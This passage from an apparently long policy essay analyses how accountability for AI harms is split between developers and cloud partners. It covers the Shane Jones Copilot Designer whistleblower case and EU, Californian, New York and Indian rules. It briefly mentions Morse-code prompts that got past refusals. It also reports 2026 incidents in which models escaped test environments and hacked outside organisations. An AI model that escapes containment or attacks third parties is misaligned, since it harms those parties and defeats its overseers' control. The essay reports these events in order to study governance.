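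Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, concludes from Cobbe and colleagues' paper that often no *single* organisation can legitimately be held accountable. Cobbe and colleagues still want to hold several organisations accountable, each for the part it controls, and they accept that one organisation will sometimes be the right target. They suggest that providers could learn more about their customers and monitor misuse, but offer no detailed plan for dividing accountability.

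More recent work, including the 2026 papers by Carlucci and colleagues and by Microsoft, has begun to set out who controls which safeguard. This is useful, but a user or an employee cannot tell from a general description where to send a complaint.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

An employee at Microsoft ran into this problem in December 2023. Shane Jones was a software engineering lead who tested image generators in his spare time and had no part in building them. Copilot Designer was Microsoft's image generator and ran on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, so it was a partner product like Bing Chat. Jones found a way past some of the safeguards against harmful images and tried to report it. Jones's *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to Microsoft's board with his earlier letters attached, and the technology news site GeekWire give this sequence of events:

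| Date | Whom Jones told | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2023 | His managers | They told him to use Microsoft's internal security reporting system |
| 1 December 2023 | The security reporting system | Staff closed the case and suggested OpenAI's website |
| 9 December 2023 | OpenAI, through its website | Jones received no reply |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI's board, in an open letter on LinkedIn | Jones deleted it after his manager said Microsoft's lawyers demanded this |
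| 30 January 2024 | Two senators, a representative and Washington state's attorney general | Senate committee staff later met him |
| 14 February 2024 | Microsoft employees, in an internal post | The post got over 70,000 views, but Copilot Designer stayed online |
| 6 March 2024 | A committee of Microsoft's board, and the FTC | The FTC confirmed that it had received his letter |

The security staff reasonably closed the case on the first day because they looked for threats to Microsoft's network and its users' accounts, and this was neither. But they sent Jones to another company instead of to the team that ran Copilot Designer. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI had an email address for such concerns, but the emails went to only five employees and senders got no tracking numbers. According to Jones, a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about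 the product to them. So there was a boundary area inside Microsoft as well as between Microsoft and OpenAI.

Both companies replied in public after the January letter. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that Jones's techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. It also said it had recommended its internal reporting channels. Jones answered that he had used one, and quoted the message closing his case. Microsoft later added that it had encouraged him to go to OpenAI because the report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had passed on his feedback. OpenAI said it had investigated as soon as it received the report and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems.

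These replies may well be accurate about the technique Jones found in December, but they do not address his wider complaint that Copilot Designer produced harmful images that nobody had asked for. He reported that the prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* that its own tests confirmed a serious problem. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 sometimes responded to innocent prompts with suggestive images, particularly of women.

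Jones thought the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but he told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems seen in Copilot Designer (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Both products used DALL-E 3, so if Jones was right, Microsoft could have prevented many of the images without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model.

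By 8 March, two days after Jones's last letters, Microsoft had changed Copilot Designer to block the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. It could still produce images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft said it continually adjusted its filters, so some of these changes may already have been in progress.

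Jones had asked Microsoft to go much further by withdrawing Copilot Designer until it was safer, or at least by warning users and changing its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to one for people aged 17 and over. Microsoft never withdrew the product, according to *Shane Jones*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and there is no public record of whether the FTC or the board acted on his requests. OpenAI eventually met him and later publicly thanked him for finding that prompts in Morse code could get around its refusals.

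Withdrawal may have been too strong a remedy for images that were mostly offensive rather than dangerous. Jones also cited the fake explicit pictures of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 as the kind of abuse he had feared. People in the online group linked to those pictures often used Microsoft's tool, but Microsoft said the pictures' origin was unclear, and there is no evidence that anyone had used the weakness he reported. His complaint about the reporting system is stronger than his case for withdrawal because it is valid even if the weakness was minor.

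| Sense of responsibility | OpenAI | Microsoft | Was there a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Trained a model with the tendency | Offered it with safeguards that let the images through | No |
| Having the duty to prevent it | Improve the model and answer reports about it | Improve the filters, warnings and age rating | Yes, in following a report from one team or company to the next |
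| Deserving blame | Some, if it ignored a clear report | Probably more, since it had repeated warnings and could change the product quickly | No |
| Owing compensation | No known claim | No known claim | Unknown |

### Real gaps and unassigned duties

There was much confusion in the Copilot Designer case about where a report should go, but little that would excuse both companies. OpenAI had published the tendency before Jones wrote to anyone, so neither company could say it was unforeseeable. Microsoft controlled the filters and the age rating. Nobody had the job of receiving the report, testing it on Microsoft's product, passing the rest to OpenAI and telling Jones the result. Microsoft could have assigned that job before the launch.

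The same is true of many apparent gaps under split control. If the contract does not say who must report abuse to whom, or who decides whether to withdraw a model urgently, the companies have left a duty unassigned. Both may deserve some blame, because they chose the terms.

The uncertainty about who authorised the India test is different again, because it comes from missing evidence. Microsoft could resolve it at any time by publishing its records.

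Even a very good contract would leave some gaps in responsibility. A model may have a defect that nobody could reasonably have expected and that two careful, independent reviews both miss. If it harms someone, nobody would deserve blame, though somebody could still owe the victim compensation. A single company could miss the same defect, so split control does not create this gap, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether both companies were careful.

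Explanations can also be incomplete. OpenAI could tell users that DALL-E 3 tended to sexualise women, and perhaps that it learned this from its training images, but might be unable to explain why a particular request about a car accident produced a particular picture. Inside a large company, a harm may result from dozens of small oversights, none serious enough to justify blaming the employee who made it, but the company can still answer for the harm as a whole.

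Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems so that at least one person in the chain understands what the system can and cannot do, and knows that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. Two companies could apply this by naming such a person for each control action. That person would need both access to the complaints and the authority to change the product, or the companies would only have chosen in advance whom to blame.

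## What the law assigns to each company

A law can assign a safety duty that OpenAI and Microsoft have left unassigned. The European Union's AI Act gives some duties to the company that supplies a model and others to the company that builds a product on it. California and New York put almost all duties on the company that trained the model. India mainly has guidance for the company that deals with the public. None of these governments wrote rules specifically for cloud partners, so it isn't obvious which duties apply to a company that runs another company's model.

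### Roles in the EU AI Act

The Act distinguishes between a model, such as GPT-4, and an AI system. Bing Chat is an AI system because Microsoft added a search engine, filters and a chat interface to GPT-4.

A *general-purpose AI model* can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries *systemic risk*, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

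The Act then gives companies roles:

- A *provider* develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name.
- A *downstream provider* builds a model into an AI system of its own. The model may come from another company.
- A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work. Somebody who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is not a deployer.

A bank is a downstream provider when it builds a staff assistant on a GPT model and a deployer when its staff use the assistant.

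*Placing on the market* means supplying a model or system in the EU for the first time, in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The Commission's examples include a cloud service and a chatbot on a web page.

### OpenAI and Microsoft in these roles

OpenAI is normally the provider of a GPT model, even when Microsoft sells the product. Both companies are American, so OpenAI may supply the model to Microsoft outside the EU. The Commission then treats the model as placed on the EU market once a product containing it arrives there. OpenAI is still the provider unless it has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case Microsoft becomes the provider.

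If Microsoft ran something like its India test in Ireland today without asking OpenAI, and OpenAI had never excluded the EU, OpenAI would be legally responsible for a release it had not approved. OpenAI could protect itself by excluding the EU in writing until it approves a release there. A partner that released the model anyway would take on the duties of a model provider, which gives it a good reason to wait.

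Microsoft is the provider of the Bing Chat system, which makes it a downstream provider. Its role in Azure OpenAI is much less clear. The AI Act has a category for distributors, but it covers companies that make an AI *system* available, according to the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the current law. A company that only passes on a model does not fit that definition.

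Microsoft could argue that Azure OpenAI only gives customers access to a model, and that it therefore has no role under the Act in what the bank builds. A regulator could reply that the model, the filters and the monitoring together form a system, and that Microsoft is the provider of that system. In the closest example in the guidelines, a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository and remains the model's provider. But a repository mostly stores files, while Microsoft runs the model and decides which answers to block.

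| Route | OpenAI | Microsoft | Business customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Provider of the model and the system | No role as owner of the servers | Deployer |
| Azure OpenAI | Provider of the model | Unclear | Downstream provider and deployer of its own assistant |
| Bing Chat | Provider of the model, unless it has excluded the EU | Downstream provider | Deployer |

### What each role requires

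Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data, and explain the model to downstream providers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this explanation covers the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, what a company needs to integrate it, and where the training data came from.

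Microsoft is therefore entitled to information about the model, but Article 53 does not require it to send any back. If Microsoft finds that a GPT model becomes abusive in long conversations, the article does not require it to tell OpenAI.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. Throughout the model's life, the provider must test it (including by attacking it), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. When the weights are on Azure, OpenAI must secure machines that belong to Microsoft and report incidents in conversations it cannot read. It can do neither reliably without Microsoft's help, so a developer that hands over its weights needs a contract that guarantees this help.

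The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed, fills in some of the detail. The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signatories agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and to tell downstream companies and users how to report problems to them. This helps with the missing feedback by giving Microsoft a way to tell OpenAI about a fault, but it doesn't require Microsoft to do so. Microsoft's commitments under the code concern models for which it is the provider.

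Under the Commission's test, a company that alters another developer's model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a change that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be more than 2 × 10²⁵. A customer can weaken a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased the systemic risk, but a customer who relied on the one-third figure would assume that it had no new duties.

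The guidelines also mention control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who made a change, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API. On Azure, the customer supplies the examples while Microsoft holds the weights and runs the fine-tuning, so by this factor Microsoft could count as having made the change.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring companies to divide the work in writing. It covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or puts a general tool to a high-risk use. The provider and its suppliers must also agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. But a search chatbot is not normally high-risk, and the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December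 2027.

### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and restrict it or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

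The AI Office and national authorities split supervision of the products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also supplies the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. It also supervises systems built into very large search engines, which have included Bing since 2023. National authorities supervise most others. The AI Office's role also covers cases where the model and system come from the same corporate group, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, but Microsoft's 27 percent stake in OpenAI would probably not put the two companies in one group.

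If a bank's assistant on Azure misleads customers, a national authority would examine the assistant and the AI Office would examine the underlying GPT model. Each regulator might think the fault lies in the system the other is examining, and the companies might also blame each other.

The AI Office has opened one channel for downstream providers to complain about a model's provider and another for whistleblowers. An employee in Shane Jones's position could at least send a report to someone outside both companies.

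### When testing is exempt

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service, with one exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Microsoft could not rely on the exemption if it repeated the India test in Europe, because it would be testing the model on ordinary users of a search engine. Calling the release a test would not secure the exemption either, because offering a free chatbot on a web page can count as placing the model on the market.

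Tests inside a company are a harder case, and two incidents from the summer of 2026 have made it urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations.

The Commission had sent its first requests for information to some leading developers by early September, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the inquiries to the two incidents. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient.

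Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them.

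Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the hack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the model was still in testing. Apollo Research interprets the testing exemption more narrowly, as ending when a model is first deployed, even if only to the company's own staff for their ordinary work.

Küsters's reading is the more natural one for a completely new model that a company is only testing, but his argument is weaker for a new version of a model already on the market. The Commission counts everything a provider develops from the same large training run as one model, and expects the provider to manage systemic risks from the start of that run. If the earlier version is already on the market, it is hard to argue that the provider is still testing the model before placing it on the market.

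The scope of the exemption matters for a developer and its cloud partner because they may share an unreleased model for months. If the exemption is wide, they could test the model together on the partner's servers with no duties under the Act, even if the model escaped and harmed a third party. Their duties would begin only when they tested it in real-world conditions or put it on the market.

### What "deploy" means in California and New York

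California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Fine-tuning and other later training by the developer count towards the total. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model's help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

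GPT-4 would probably have been too small for California's law to cover. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is a fifth of California's threshold and twice the EU's.

The text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines *deploy* as giving a third party access to a model so that it can use, change or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

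An ordinary handover of weights to a cloud partner counts as a deployment because the partner is a third party that will use the model, copy it and combine it with other software. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time of the handover, which may be months before the public sees a product. The report must list the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions, and give people a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks.

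Handing over a model for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer that wants to keep a new model secret has a reason to call the handover an evaluation for as long as that is plausible. That description is not very plausible once the partner has announced a product.

If the partner then evaluates the model on the public, both companies could deny having deployed it. The developer could say that it only gave the partner the model for evaluation, and the partner could say that it was only evaluating. The wording seems to refer to the purpose of whoever grants the access, so it may not matter that search users came to search rather than to evaluate a model. A genuine public test might therefore fall outside California's definition, although the EU expressly keeps such tests within its law.

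The cloud partner has few duties of its own under California law. The rules on frameworks and incident reports apply to a frontier developer's own models. The rule on transparency reports is worded more broadly. It requires a frontier developer to publish a report before deploying "a new frontier model", without specifying that the model must be its own. A cloud partner that had trained a large enough model to count as a frontier developer might therefore need to publish a report before deploying another company's model. The legislature probably did not intend this, but it is a fair reading of the text.

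New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definitions of "deploy" and "frontier developer". The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

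The two states differ more on incident reports. California gives a frontier developer 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident, while New York gives it 72 hours after it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Both deadlines depend on what the developer knows. If the incident happens on Azure, Microsoft may know first and have no duty to report it under either law. Both states accept reports from the public, so a Microsoft engineer could send one voluntarily.

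New York also requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement that names three people whom officials can contact. The bill text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* provides for action against "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure "as required by this section". The section requires disclosures only of large frontier developers, so a cloud partner running a model whose developer has filed properly is probably safe. If the developer has not filed, the clause might let New York act against the partner.

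### India's advisory and its quick revision

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology briefly demanded much more. On 1 March 2024, after a row over an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, it sent online platforms an advisory requiring them to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to users in India. Platforms also had to label the models' answers as possibly unreliable and report within 15 days what they had done to comply.

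If the advisory had applied in 2022, Microsoft would have needed the Indian government's permission for the Bing test as well as the DSB's approval. The ministry issued the advisory three months before Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the test appeared, so it was not a response to that test.

Founders and investors protested that the rule would hold back Indian startups. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister, replied within days that the rule was meant for large platforms. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry had the legal power to require permission through an advisory, and the ministry had not published a procedure for granting it.

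On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and compliance report requirements. Platforms should still label under-tested models and tell users, through a consent pop-up or similar means, that the answers may be unreliable. Such a notice helps users distrust wrong answers, but it does not require anyone to test the model first.

India's national AI governance guidelines of November 2025 also take a lighter approach, recommending existing laws and voluntary commitments instead of a separate AI law for now. They note that the country's information technology law, written in 2000, does not clearly classify developers and the companies that deploy their models. The guidelines propose clarifying these roles and grading liability by a company's function, the level of risk and the care it took. These changes would suit split control well, but they are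 still only recommendations.

### One public test under each law

Suppose a Californian developer trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and gives it to a cloud partner for evaluation. The partner has never trained a frontier model. In December 2026, without asking the developer, the partner puts the model into its search engine for 5,000 people in one country. One of them follows the model's advice about combining two medicines and is hospitalized with serious injuries.

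| Place of the test | Who must assess the risks first | Who must report the injury | Who answers to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | The developer, or the partner if the developer had excluded the EU | The same company, to the AI Office | That company for the model, the partner for the chatbot |
| United States, under California's law | The developer, for catastrophic risks only | Nobody | The developer, for its framework and public statements |
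| United States, under New York's law from January 2027 | The developer, for catastrophic risks only | Nobody | The developer, for its framework, statements and disclosure |
| India | Nobody | Nobody | The partner, loosely, for labelling the model |

Ireland has the fullest protection, but that protection depends on information the developer may not have. If the developer is the model's provider, it must report serious harm to a person's health, but only the partner has seen the conversation, so the developer could honestly say it knew about neither the injury nor the test. The partner's clearest duty under the Act would be to tell users that they are talking to an AI.

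The American laws cover catastrophes, loss of control that kills or injures somebody, and a few other extreme events, so one serious injury is not enough by itself. If the chatbot had helped somebody kill 60 people with a biological weapon, the Californian developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. As written, that duty applies wherever the deaths happened and whether or not the developer had deployed the model, so it should apply even to a test in India.

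India requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. This rule would cover a theft of the model's weights from the partner's Indian servers, but not dangerous medical advice given by the model.

The injured user might still win compensation under ordinary law. The EU's new directive on defective products covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the maker of a product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable for the whole of the damage. An injured user in Ireland could sue the partner over the chatbot, the developer over the model, or both, without needing to know which company had been careless. The companies could argue afterwards about how to divide the compensation between them.

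None of these laws requires both companies to approve the test. If the developer had refused, the partner might have broken a contract by going ahead, but the refusal alone would not have made the test illegal in any of the four places.

### Whom Microsoft's proposals would bind

In its December 2026 paper, Microsoft called for compulsory government tests, which would go further than these laws. Earlier that year, the company had agreed to work with American and British government institutes on testing its own frontier models, according to its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. Those agreements were voluntary, and the announcement does not mention OpenAI's models on Azure.

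The paper's summary does not specify who would have to submit a model for testing. If the developer were responsible, OpenAI would submit a GPT model and Microsoft could use the result, but the test would miss faults that arise only in the finished product. A law could instead prohibit anyone from offering a frontier model to the public until it had passed. Microsoft would then have had to wait for the model to pass before running a public test like the one in India, however the companies had divided the work.

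Microsoft's proposals on customers would bind it more directly. It wants "Know Your Customer" checks, like those at banks, at several points between the chip and the user. Companies would identify who is getting large amounts of computing power or special access to dangerous capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. They would also watch for signs of serious misuse. Microsoft would have these duties on Azure even for models that OpenAI built.

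Microsoft also wants governments to agree on when a customer needs closer scrutiny. Such an agreement could have affected its sales to ByteDance and other Chinese companies, which reportedly faced no additional checks on Azure. But a company can know who its customer is and still sell to them, so the agreement would not make Microsoft adopt OpenAI's policy on China.

A third proposal is an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or terminate unauthorised activity in high-consequence systems. For a GPT model on Azure, only Microsoft could build one that worked without OpenAI's cooperation. A law based on this proposal would have to state whether OpenAI, or a government, could order Microsoft to use the brake.

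### The objection to giving both companies duties

The main objection to regulating both companies is that each may rely on the other to do the work. Two sets of duties also cost more, and a small cloud company may be unable to repeat a large developer's tests. On this view, the law should put the duty on whichever company can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an approach the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in his work on accidents. For a dangerous ability in a model's weights, that is usually the developer, since it can fix the model once for everyone.

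New York's act puts the main duties on developers, but this does not stop the companies from blaming each other, because a large developer can still argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. If the developer is right, as it may be when the cloud company removed a filter, the act imposes few duties on the cloud company that the state could enforce.

The objection is much more persuasive against giving both companies the same duty than against giving each company duties that match its own control actions. OpenAI can test the weights more easily than Microsoft can, but Microsoft can more easily test Bing's search results, watch Azure for abuse and delay its own launch. A small cloud company could rely on the developer's tests and still report what it saw. Faults that come from combining the model with the product are harder to assign. The law could make the company that starts the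 release responsible for testing the combination, and require the other company to supply the information needed for that test.
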